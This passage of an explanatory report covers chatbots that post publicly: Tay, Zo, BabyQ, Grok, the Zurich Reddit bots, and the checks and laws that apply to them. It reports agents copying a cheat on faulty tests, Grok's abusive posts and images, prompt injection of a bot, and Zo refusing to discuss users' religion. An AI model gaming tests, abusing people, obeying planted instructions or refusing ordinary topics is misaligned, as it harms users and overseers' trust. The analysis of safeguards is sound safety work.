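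Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The agents had not chosen their neighbours, so the gap cannot be explained by similar agents choosing each other, which may be the whole explanation in human networks.

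The results show that bad behaviour can spread between agents through what they read, with no change to the models. A hostile thread can affect Grok in the same way, but here other agents can also read each new cheat. Upvotes on a forum might work like the "accepted" label, and Moltbook's agents rarely downvoted anything.

But agents have less reason to copy an insult than a cheat. The honest agents were stuck, and the cheat showed them a way to pass, whereas an agent on a forum can post without abusing anybody. The result also depended on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. To find out whether agents copy abuse on social media, researchers would need to show them the same abusive post with many upvotes or none, and then compare what they wrote in other threads.

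Two of Vaid's findings suggest that the habit may not last. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes, 39% cheated if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An insult about Quillham can stay in an agent's notes for weeks if the agent writes it down, but in this experiment the notes passed on little of the tendency to cheat. But agents that stayed in the same conversation were much more affected, and 70% cheated again on a new problem.

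Warnings from other agents reduced cheating. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were less effective once the cheat had been accepted in the record, and 82% still cheated.

### Undisclosed accounts that people did review

Researchers at the University of Zurich caused a scandal by posting comments written by language models, even though they kept a person in the loop. From late 2024 to early 2025, they ran accounts on Reddit's r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts didn't disclose that the comments were AI-written. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it.

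The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it, to make sure it wasn't harmful. They posted 1,783 comments over about four months, or roughly 15 a day, so they had plenty of time to do this. The accounts were therefore not posting chatbots in the strict sense, and they were supervised much more closely than MJ Rathbun. Yet the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, another model had guessed the other person's age, sex and politics from their old posts, so that the argument could appeal to them.

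Reading each comment for harmful language couldn't prevent the deception, because an invented life story may contain none. The deception was part of the experiment, and the researchers running it also checked the comments. A moderator who was told that an AI had written them would have rejected them, since the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. After the complaints, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

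## Checks before and after a post is published

An operator can check for bad posts at several points, from the request that triggers the chatbot to the hours after a post appears. Most of these checks are older than large language models, and hobbyists who made Twitter bots had worked out many of them by 2016. According to Boing Boing (2016), the journalist Sarah Jeong interviewed some of these hobbyists about Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and they were shocked that the company seemed to have skipped the basics.

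### Who can set the chatbot off

Darius Kazemi's *Basic Twitter bot etiquette* (2013) says a bot shouldn't mention or follow people who haven't opted in, use an existing hashtag, or exceed Twitter's limits on activity. People could opt in by tweeting "mention me" at the bot, which would add them to a list. Rob Dubbin's bot Olivia Taters replied only to its own followers.

Tay replied to the bot maker Allison Parrish, who had shared a tweet that mentioned Tay's account but had not written to it. The newsletter Exolymph quotes Parrish's complaint that a verified account was ignoring Twitter's terms for automated posting.

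An opt-in rule mainly protects people who never asked the chatbot for anything. If Grok had edited photos only for the accounts that posted them, strangers could not have replied to a musician's New Year's Eve picture and had Grok undress her in the same thread. They could still have saved the picture and posted it themselves, but that would have taken an extra step, and she might never have seen the result.

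The opt-in rule protects the operator much less. The fan with the racist handle had opted in to the Patriots' 2014 promotion, and 4chan's users would gladly have followed Tay if it had replied only to followers.

### Word lists and forbidden subjects

Later in 2013, Kazemi published wordfilter, a small program that let other people's bots block the same words he kept out of his own bots' posts. Kazemi (2013) explains in *New npm package for bot-makers* that it rejects any text containing a listed string of letters, even inside a longer word, so it rejects "homogenous" and "Pakistan". He was willing to lose a few such words because people constantly invent new compound slurs. The list also reflects his own taste. It covers racist, sexist and ableist words but deliberately leaves out ordinary swearing.

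This kind of matching would probably have caught the Patriots fan's handle, unless the fan had disguised the slur with digits. It would also have stopped many of the sentences users dictated to Tay. "It's easy to make it so that robots never say slurs," the bot maker Parker Higgins told Jeong in an interview quoted in Model View Culture's *Artificial Intelligence and the Virtual/IRL Divide*. But no list of slurs would have stopped Coca-Cola's account from publishing Hitler's description of his father, or Grok from writing "every damn time" about a Jewish surname. Dubbin had a filter too, but Olivia Taters kept producing offensive remarks that got past it.

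Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018), in *Let's Talk About Race*, object that a filter that blocks "Pakistan" makes a whole country and its diaspora invisible. This matters more for a chatbot that answers questions than for a bot that tweets random combinations of words, because some users will ask the chatbot about subjects such as Pakistani cricket.

Microsoft scripted Tay's answers on some subjects. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* mentions answers about Eric Garner, a Black man who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. Microsoft apparently also scripted Tay's handling of Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. Thomas's post on Exploring Possibility Space gives this as an example of Tay's filtering, although Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* (2017) suggests that Microsoft should have prepared Tay for Gamergate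 as it did for Garner.

Yet Tay also posted abuse of Zoë Quinn, the first target of Gamergate. A rule that looks for the word "Gamergate" doesn't catch a message that only names Quinn. Any filtering Microsoft had built evidently didn't stop the repeat command from posting abuse that users dictated. A check run on each post after every other part of the program had finished would have covered both cases.

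### Zo and the cost of refusing

Microsoft released Tay's successor, Zo, in December 2016 and programmed it to avoid politics and religion. *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes a Quartz writer's on-and-off conversations with Zo over more than a year. When the writer typed "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. When the writer added "for being Muslim", Zo replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It also dismissed a remark about a song played at a bar mitzvah, but chatted cheerfully about going to church on Sunday. If a user persisted with a forbidden subject, Zo left the conversation.

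Microsoft's chatbot Zo was meant for teenagers, and the Quartz article argues that a Jewish or Muslim girl who confided in it would learn that her religion was an unacceptable subject. An operator who counts only offensive posts will miss this harm. Microsoft told Quartz that it was using "checks and balances to protect [Zo] from exploitation". Soon after Quartz contacted Microsoft, Zo began to change the subject less abruptly when users mentioned Jews or Arabs.

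The restrictions didn't stop Zo from commenting on religion and politics. In July 2017 a BuzzFeed News reporter asked it about healthcare, and in its fourth message Zo replied that the Quran was "very violent". If Zo's filter mainly checked what users wrote, a question about healthcare would not have set it off, because the religious remark was in the answer. But when the reporter sent only Osama bin Laden's name, which any list of political subjects should have caught, Zo gave an opinion on his capture. Microsoft said that such replies were rare, that it had taken action, and that it objected to them mainly because they wouldn't encourage people to keep chatting.

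### BabyQ and what counts as a failure

Tencent took the chatbot BabyQ off its messaging service QQ in the summer of 2017, after the bot answered "no" when a user asked whether it loved the Communist Party. Radio Free Asia's *China's Tencent Takes Down Chatbot After it Criticizes the Ruling Party* quotes more of its answers, including "We must democratize." Some of the exchanges are less certain than others because people shared them as screenshots, and Reuters could not verify one in which the bot called the political system corrupt and useless.

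A representative of Turing Robot, the Beijing company that developed BabyQ, told This Week in Asia (*My China Dream is moving to the United States*) that the company treated all political questions as sensitive and had a database of more than 100,000 sensitive words. But such a list can't include "no", because the word is harmless on its own, and only someone who has read the question can tell what it means in BabyQ's answer.

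It is unclear whether the government ordered the removal or Tencent acted on its own. *Chinese chatbots re-educated to answer sensitive questions about the country* (2017) reports that Reuters tested BabyQ on its developer's website that August, and that it answered several questions about the party with "How about we change the topic". XiaoIce, which Tencent had removed at the same time, was still available on another app, where it said it was "too young to understand" Chinese politics.

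Technically, this is the same remedy Microsoft used for Zo. A filter blocks whatever its operator sets it to block, and operators want different things. Tencent withdrew a chatbot after it expressed political dissent, Microsoft wanted its chatbot to avoid politics entirely, and xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. A chatbot that rarely fails by its operator's standard may therefore still fail often by other people's standards.

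### Classifiers on requests and replies

A toxicity classifier can catch abuse that contains no listed word, because it is trained on examples of abuse. The operator can run it on the user's request, the chatbot's draft or both. Checking requests would have worked well against the "vulgar" posts of March 2026, when users openly asked for abuse and named the target. Only a check of the draft could have caught the reply about the surname Steinberg, which Grok wrote when a user asked it to identify somebody.

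xAI announced a check of this kind on the night of 8 July 2025, but little is known about what it did. According to Michigan Public, Grok had already stopped answering in text that afternoon, which would explain the immediate lull. Three days later xAI listed what it had done: it had deleted the old instructions, simulated the threads that had triggered the abuse, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. The list doesn't mention a filter on posts. If there was one by March 2026, it let through racist abuse of Islam and Hinduism.

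Newer moderation tools can read pictures and whole conversations, but they make many mistakes. Fontana and colleagues used one on Grok's images, and about four in ten of its flags were wrong. Subtle text is even harder to moderate, and OpenAI's moderation tool barely helped when Cheruvu and colleagues used it to remove politely worded hate from training data.

Neither study measured sarcasm separately, though it presents a similar problem. Quartz contrasts "We're all Jews here", which a guest might say at a family party, with "They're all Jews here", which is probably antisemitic. "Every damn time" seems harmless without the surname above it. Classifiers that score each reply on its own, as Detoxify did for Migliarini and colleagues, can't use that context.

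Showing the checker the whole thread should help with sarcasm, but if the checker is itself a language model, anyone in the thread can write instructions for it, just as they can for the chatbot.

A check may also work less well in some languages than in others. In 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism, found that the most widely used chatbots were all worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ADL*. The League tested chatbots, not moderation tools, but operators increasingly use the same kind of model for both.

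### What it costs to check a million replies

Suppose a chatbot posts 1,000,000 replies a day, about three times as many as Grok did in August 2025. If 0.09% of its drafts are harmful, the share that the classifier flagged in the @GrokSet data, that is 900 harmful replies a day.

If 900 of a chatbot's 1,000,000 replies are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of them stops 855 and lets 45 through. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,100 harmless replies, it raises 9,991 false alarms. Only about 8% of its 10,846 flags are then for harmful replies, because there are more than 1,100 harmless replies for every harmful one.

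Checking the flags at 30 seconds each takes about 90 hours, or a day's work for eleven or twelve people. Reading all one million replies at the same speed would take more than 8,000 hours.

The operator can shorten the queue with a less sensitive setting. The table compares the first setting with one that catches 70% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It also shows the first setting's results on a bad day, when 1% of the drafts are harmful.

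| Case | Harmful replies that get through | Replies flagged | Share of flags that are harmful | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 45 | 10,846 | 8% | 90 |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 270 | 1,629 | 39% | 14 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1%, on a bad day | 500 | 19,400 | 49% | 162 |

On the bad day the queue nearly doubles, and the operator is unlikely to have a second team available. The assumed 95% catch rate is also optimistic for that day, because once one user finds a wording that gets past the classifier, others can copy it.

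These figures assume that reviewers never make mistakes. Someone who has approved eleven harmless replies in a row may well approve the twelfth without reading it properly. If reviewers approve one in ten of the harmful replies they check, about 85 more harmful replies get published at the first setting, nearly twice as many as the classifier missed.

Human approval would have stopped the Patriots' jersey post and most of Grok's posts about Hitler, because anyone can see what is wrong with them. It would probably not have stopped Grok from wrongly saying that footage of the Boston protest was from 2017, because the reply was polite and nobody can trace a video's source in 30 seconds. Approval also depends on who gives it. University of Zurich researchers read comments from an invented trauma counsellor and still posted them.

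An operator can save a great deal of work by having people approve what a chatbot learns instead of what it posts, because each fact needs approval only once, however often the chatbot uses it. Lauren Kunze, chief executive of the chatbot company Pandorabots, told Quartz that its bots remember details within one conversation, but a person has to approve anything they retain for use with everyone. She said 4chan users had repeatedly tried and failed to corrupt the company's chatbot Mitsuku. Kunze was promoting a product, but the method is sound. It would not have prevented abuse of Tay's repeat command, because Tay could post a dictated sentence without learning it.

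### Waiting, starting small and doing less

With the first setting, only about 1% of replies have to wait for a person to review them, and the rest can go out at once. Grok usually answers within three minutes, but because the median request comes hours after the thread began, many users would hardly notice if a flagged reply took an hour. Delay matters more during breaking news, when people want an answer quickly, but Grok's answers are also least reliable then.

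Operators can also learn a lot before a bot goes public. *What does it mean to build bots ethically?* (Rosenberg, 2016) quotes an interview in which Kazemi told Jeong that Tay's makers should have "just run a million iterations" and read as many of the results as they could. But reading a sample can miss rare failures. If someone reads 3,000 randomly chosen replies and finds nothing harmful, they can be fairly confident only that the true rate is below 0.1%, which at a million replies a day still allows nearly 1,000 harmful ones. The test also finds only the failures that its inputs trigger, so a million friendly greetings would never have revealed Tay's repeat command.

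xAI says it does test Grok before changes go live, including with simulated users who resemble the people on X. Its description covers new versions of the language model in some detail, whereas the July 2025 failure came from an update to other code. The statement doesn't explain whether that update went through the same tests.

In a staged release, the operator starts with a small audience and expands if nothing goes wrong. Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft first put Zo on one messaging app, and Engadget's *Microsoft's "Zo" chatbot picked up some offensive habits* (2017) attributes this caution to what happened with Tay. By 2018 Zo was on five services, including Twitter. Zo's remark about the Quran was still unpleasant, but Zo made it in a private chat with a reporter.

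For Grok, a staged release could mean using a new version for 1% of replies. Suppose the July update produced 100 openly antisemitic posts among 200,000 replies over 16 hours. At 1%, it would have produced about one such post in that time. This would have done far less harm, but staff could easily have missed the post and released the update to everyone. xAI would have been more likely to catch the fault by testing the update on the most hostile threads and having someone read the drafts without posting them.

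Rivas and colleagues suggest that Tay might have done better on a well-moderated site for programmers, such as GitHub. This seems less convincing now than it did in 2020, because MJ Rathbun has since attacked a software maintainer.

Giving a chatbot a narrower task helps if it also limits what the chatbot can post. A bus company's bot that only fills in a route number and a time can't easily post an insult, because a program can check both against the timetable. Coca-Cola's bot also had a narrow task, but its posts included whatever people had tweeted. The remoteli.io bot was supposed to discuss only remote work, but users got around this by telling it to do something else.

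Kazemi's own bots rarely talked to people. He tried to make them seem "as inhuman and alien as possible" because he thought a cruel remark hurts less when it plainly comes from a machine. Microsoft gave both Tay and Zo the personality of a teenage girl.

### Limits on how fast it posts

A limit on how often Tay could post would have prevented its second failure. During its accidental return in March 2016, the account got stuck repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest". Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* explains that it posted this several times a second and mentioned its own username each time, which put the message in more than 200,000 people's feeds. Tay was probably replying to itself. A rule against replying to its own posts or a limit on identical messages would also have broken the loop.

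Limits like these catch mass posting, such as the spam campaign that put about 5,000 posts on Moltbook in a minute. They don't stop a single damaging post, like the one MJ Rathbun published to attack Scott Shambaugh.

A slower bot is also easier to supervise. Dubbin regularly deleted Olivia Taters' worst tweets by hand and then adjusted the program, and most of the bot makers Jeong interviewed deleted some tweets. Dubbin was amazed that anybody would let a bot tweet "ten thousand times an hour" and not expect to regret it. His criticism still applies at Tay's average rate, which was closer to 6,000.

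### Who is watching

Outsiders can help monitor a chatbot if the operator shows them its instructions, as they did in February 2025 with the line about Musk and Trump. In May, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and let people comment on "every prompt change", IT-Online reports. It also promised a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers its automated systems had missed.

After the July failure, Willison found that the published prompts had never contained the line about not being afraid to offend people. He called xAI's manual process for updating them "clearly not adequate" and suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use. That would have exposed the line on the night of 7 July if the system published everything the model received, but somebody would still have had to read it at that hour and guess its effect. Lawmakers later asked xAI which of the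 checks it had promised in May it had introduced (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

Publishing a chatbot's prompt makes fixes easier to inspect. When xAI changed the prompt to stop Grok 4 from looking up Musk's opinions, Willison could read and judge the new line the same day.

An operator can also set an alarm for a jump in the number of flagged replies. The first classifier in the table would normally flag about 141 of Grok's 13,000 replies an hour, give or take a dozen. If 1% of the replies became harmful, it would flag about 250, and the operator would know within the hour. But 100 antisemitic posts spread over 16 hours would add only about six flags an hour, too few to distinguish from chance. Readers are better at noticing these posts, because one post praising Hitler is enough to make someone complain.

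### Switching it off

According to xAI, its staff noticed Grok's "undesired responses" on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. They disabled the account's replies at about 3:13 pm Pacific time. Even if they noticed the problem just before noon, Grok kept posting for more than three hours afterward, or about 40,000 replies at its August rate.

xAI spent some of that time looking for the cause, but it didn't need to know the cause to stop the posts. It could have switched Grok off first, or gone back to the version from before 11 pm the previous night. The likely reason for waiting is that nearly all of those 40,000 replies were harmless and people wanted them. An operator that decides beforehand what will trigger a shutdown doesn't have to weigh this up in the middle of a crisis.

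Somebody also has to be willing to switch the chatbot off. The owner of the agent MJ Rathbun could have stopped it at any time, but left it running for six days after the attack.

Switching a chatbot off leaves its earlier posts online until the operator or the platform removes them. The same company runs Grok and X. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the British regulator Ofcom still had serious concerns about how effectively X removes illegal hate and terrorist content, whoever posts it.

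## Who answers for what a chatbot posts

In February 2015, Dutch police questioned the programmer Jeffry van der Goot about a death threat posted by his Twitter bot, which randomly recombined pieces of his old tweets. In an exchange with another bot, it had posted that it wanted to kill people, apparently in connection with an event in Amsterdam. Another programmer had written the code, but Van der Goot said the police held him responsible because the bot used his name and his words. He deleted the bot at their request, and the matter apparently ended there.

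An account's owner is an obvious person to hold responsible, because the owner chose to let a program publish sentences that nobody had read and can stop it at any time. But a threat is usually a crime only if somebody had a guilty state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required at least recklessness, meaning the speaker knew others might well take the words as a threat and went ahead anyway. A hobbyist whose bot produces one threat by chance has probably not been reckless, but may have been if they leave it running after the third.

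With other chatbots, one company may own the account, develop the program and even run the platform.

| Chatbot | Owner of the account | Developer | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Goot's bot | Van der Goot | Another programmer | Twitter |
| Tay | Microsoft | Microsoft | Twitter |
| The remoteli.io bot | A jobs website | OpenAI, for the language model | Twitter |
| Grok | xAI | xAI | X, which has the same parent company |

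### The argument over Tay

Microsoft had no outside developer to blame for Tay. In his apology, Peter Lee blamed the tweets on a coordinated attack, but said Microsoft took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". Lee accepted blame for failing to foresee the attack, but left the blame for the tweets themselves with the attackers.

Zoë Quinn, whom Tay had abused, thought the abuse was easy to foresee and tweeted that designers who weren't asking "how could this be used to hurt someone" had failed. IEEE Spectrum explains that a bot learning to speak on a platform full of abuse will naturally learn some of it. Caroline Sinders, whom New America quotes, called it a "design flaw" if people can teach a bot to be racist.

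Both assumed that Tay had learned from its users. If users dictated most of the worst tweets, as the evidence suggests, Microsoft looks more careless, because it is easier to predict how 4chan will use a repeat command than what a chatbot will learn from strangers. The users look worse too, because they wrote those tweets themselves.

In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017), the computer ethicists Marty Wolf, Keith Miller and Frances Grodzinsky argue that developers owe more care when they release software that changes in response to the public than when they release ordinary software. One reason is that developers can test only the version that exists before people start using it. But a chatbot that learns nothing can post the same abuse, as Grok did in July 2025, so the lack of review before posting seems a better reason for extra care than the program's ability to learn.

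In *Talking to Bots* (2016), Gina Neff and Peter Nagy studied what Twitter users wrote about Tay. Some users saw Tay as a victim that reflected the people around it, and others saw it as a threat. Neff and Nagy use the term "symbiotic agency" for actions that people and a program produce together. The term describes a chatbot in a hostile thread quite well, but it doesn't help a court decide who should pay. A company could also use it to spread its own share of the blame over thousands of strangers. New America accepts that Tay was a mirror of sorts, but objects that the reflection was "profoundly mediated" because Microsoft had chosen the training data, the filters and the platform.

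How much blame a user deserves depends on how the user's words reached the post. A user who dictates a slur for the chatbot to post is the slur's author, and is much more to blame than one whose swearing in a thread makes Grok more likely to swear at a third person. If an operator retrains a chatbot on a million conversations, usually no single user is responsible for what it says afterwards. The operator is the only party involved in all three cases.

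### xAI's case against its users

xAI was still blaming users for the illegal images in November 2026, when Virginia and Oregon sued. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, quotes a statement from SpaceXSI, the new name of xAI, which blamed "bad actors" and called for their prosecution.

A person who asks a chatbot for an intimate image of somebody bears some responsibility for it, because they usually know that the subject hasn't agreed. In Britain, it has been an offence since 6 February 2026 to create or request an intimate image of somebody without their consent (Ofcom, 2026). A few repeat requesters were behind much of the abuse on X that spring, so action against them could prevent a good deal of it.

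On 14 July 2026 xAI sued one of its own users, accusing him of making child sexual abuse material with Grok. *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* (Maruf) calls it one of the first such suits by a technology company. *Grok stories* (Masnick and Bode) explains that xAI's terms of service contain an indemnity clause, in which users promise to cover the company's losses. xAI wants the court to make the man pay for the lawsuits his victims bring against the company. xAI also states in its complaint that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material, leading to at least 244 arrests.

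A company with an indemnity still owes victims the same amount but can seek repayment from the user, and few individuals could pay. Masnick has long argued that users, not platforms, should be liable for what users do online. But he couldn't recall another platform suing a user for using the platform's own tools, and he pointed out that Musk had promoted the trend.

Punishing users also depends on the company's help. One victim's suit alleges that xAI reported the images of her but attached only the original photograph, and then didn't respond when police asked for the generated images and the user's address data. If that is true, xAI made the user harder to catch, even though it wants such users prosecuted.

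### Does immunity cover a platform's own chatbot?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law, protects websites from most lawsuits over what other people post on them. A court may not treat a platform as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". If a user posts on X that a baker poisons the bread, the baker can sue the user but not X.

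If Grok makes the accusation, it is much less clear whether xAI is immune. Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Grok's model generated the words, and xAI built the model and wrote its instructions. On a plain reading, then, xAI at least helped to create the post and has no immunity for it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it doesn't cover what generative AI produces. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, but the court decided that case without ruling on the point.

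A company can argue that its chatbot only processes what other people supply, since users make the requests and the facts come from web pages and posts. Courts have protected some automated processing of this kind. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court held Google immune from liability for a search snippet that combined text from two court cases, making it seem that a man had been involved in a child abuse case. Defenders of immunity also worry that companies would withdraw useful tools if they could be sued over any of millions of answers.

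Courts often ask whether the company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful, a test that a federal appeals court developed in a 2008 case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com. The answer would probably vary from post to post. When Tay repeated a sentence that a user dictated, the user had supplied everything unlawful in it, so Microsoft would have had a good claim to immunity. When a user asked Grok to be vulgar about Liverpool fans, the user chose the target and the tone, but Grok supplied the false accusation. In an undressing request, the user supplies a photo and an idea, and Grok produces the picture that harms the victim.

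By the end of 2025 no appeals court had decided whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's own output, but two rulings favour people suing over chatbots. In 2024 a federal appeals court held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. That reasoning should apply more strongly to Grok, which writes new sentences rather than choosing which of other people's videos to show. In May 2025 a Florida judge let a lawsuit over a teenager's death proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, which had based its defence on free speech rather than Section 230.

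X could also argue that xAI is a separate company, so Grok's posts come from "another" content provider and X merely hosts them. If courts accepted this, a group of companies could keep the immunity by putting its chatbot and its platform in different subsidiaries. A court might well reject the argument, especially since X built the button that sends users' photos to Grok.

A company that loses immunity can still win the case. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won in May 2025, partly because it had warned about errors and because the journalist hadn't believed the claim. Those defences would be weaker for a public post, because thousands of people may read it, often in a screenshot without any warning, and the person suing needs to find only some who believed it.

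### The American letters and lawsuits

On 21 July 2025, fourteen senators and two members of the House, from both parties, wrote to Musk about antisemitic posts Grok had made that month. In the letter, published by a member of the U.S. Senate (2025), they said that Grok had repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour. They asked how xAI tested its updates, whether the tests had shown any warning signs, and whether it planned versions in which antisemitic remarks would count as "a feature rather than a bug". They requested answers by 11 August but set no penalty for failing to reply.

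American law offers few grounds for action over a chatbot's hateful posts. It protects most hateful speech, and a remark about Jewish surnames in general doesn't defame any particular person. But many states already had laws against sexualised images of real people.

In January 2026, at least 30 attorneys general wrote jointly to xAI. According to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, they wanted xAI to make Grok incapable of producing such images and to let all X users control whether Grok could edit their content. California also ordered xAI to stop. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* accuses the company of creating the images and of "aiding and abetting" their creation. The aiding and abetting charge would still apply if a court decided that the user was the real author. Arizona opened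 its own investigation, according to State AG Report's *AGs Step Up AI Accountability*.

The lawsuits came later.

| Filed in 2026 | Who sued | Whom they sued | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Three Tennessee teenagers, in a class action | xAI | Others used Grok to make sexualised images of them |
| 24 March | The city of Baltimore | xAI | Breach of consumer protection law |
| 14 July | xAI | One of its users | Breach of its terms of service |
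| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon, separately | SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI | Breach of consumer protection law |
| 1 December | New Mexico | Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX | Unfair and deceptive practices |

Baltimore's lawyers told Stempel (2026) that the city was the largest to sue xAI over the images (*Baltimore sues Elon Musk's xAI over Grok sexual 'deepfakes'*). New Mexico sued both xAI and Musk personally, and alleges that the companies ignored years of warnings, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026).

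Consumer protection law gives the states a way around Section 230. The Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* reports that the states accuse the company of promoting X and Grok as safe while failing to prevent the abuse. The company made those promises itself, regardless of who counts as the author of the pictures. If the states can prove that the promises were false and misled people, they may win without a ruling on whether Section 230 immunity covers Grok's output. Their claims about missing safeguards are more vulnerable to a Section 230 defense, because the defense can argue that these claims are really about what users made.

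Barmann reports that Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, with the number of violations to be settled at trial. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) reports that New Mexico is seeking $5,000 for each, plus the defendants' profits. How a court counts violations will matter more than the amount for each one. At Virginia's rate, the penalty would be $2.5 million if a court counted a thousand images, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled account holders.

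SpaceXSI has replied that sexual images of children and explicit images of people who haven't consented have "no place on X or in Grok", and that it acted promptly to tighten its protections. On 5 December 2026 the oldest of the three state cases was twelve days old, and the courts had not yet tested any of this.

### European and British duties to assess risk

The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires very large platforms to look for serious risks in their own services and reduce them. A platform can break this rule without writing any posts itself, so European regulators can mostly avoid the question of who wrote a post.

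On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act impose these duties (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

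X seems to have a weak defence on the first point. Vergnolle found no mention of Grok as a risk in X's three annual risk reports, one of which rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. X could reply that most of the reports came before the editing feature, although Grok had been posting publicly since early 2025 and its failures that May and July were obvious.

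The investigation into Grok was still open in early December 2026. The Commission's only earlier fine against X, for €120 million in December 2025, concerned matters such as its blue checkmarks, not Grok. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the fine followed a two-year investigation, and that the US Justice Department asked in September 2026 to support X's challenge in court. If the Grok investigation also takes two years, a decision would come in early 2028.

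The British regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open. Ofcom has narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. It found that accounts without an age check could see some pornography on X. X fixed this fault, which wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to have the site blocked.

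In Britain, an image that a chatbot makes for one user in private, without searching the internet, is mostly outside the Act unless it is pornographic. If Grok posts the same image in a thread on X, other users can see it and the duties on illegal content can apply. For this reason Ofcom is investigating X, but said in February that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. Britain's data protection regulator has opened its own investigation of both companies.

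The Act's wording doesn't fit a platform's own chatbot well. It covers content from users, and a bot counts as a user only if the platform's operator doesn't control it, so Grok's account may well not count. But the Act also covers content a user generates with an automated tool, so Ofcom could treat the person who tagged Grok as the source of the image, though X would still be responsible for the risk.

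### Disclosure duties and the ban on undressing tools

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply AI systems to make sure people know they are dealing with one, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to publish text informing the public on matters of public interest must also disclose the use of AI, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception doesn't cover chatbots that post without review.

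Suppliers must also mark AI output in a way that software can detect. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. People who use AI for non-professional purposes are largely exempt from the duties on users, so somebody like Van der Goot would probably not have to label a bot. A narrower California law, in force since 2019, forbids using an undisclosed bot to mislead people in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

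Disclosure would have made a difference on 4chan and Reddit, where people argued with posts without knowing an AI had written them. It would have done little to prevent Grok's failures, because everyone who asked it for a picture knew it was an AI.

A separate ban took effect in the EU on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, and those that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, suppliers must build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection. The developer therefore has this duty regardless of what the user typed.

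Many of the pictures Grok made in January showed adults in bikinis, and the term "intimate parts" in the EU ban may not cover them. Enforcement may also be uneven. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule before enforcing its existing ones.

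### A South Korean fine and three national blocks

South Korea is one of the few countries to have finished a case against a chatbot's maker. In April 2021 its privacy regulator ordered Scatter Lab, which had built Lee Luda from private messages, to pay 103.3 million won, then about $93,000. The penalty was for using people's messages without proper consent, not for Luda's remarks about minorities. Under privacy law, the regulator had a clear rule to apply and could identify the victims. That law would be less help against a company that obtained its data lawfully but let its chatbot insult people.

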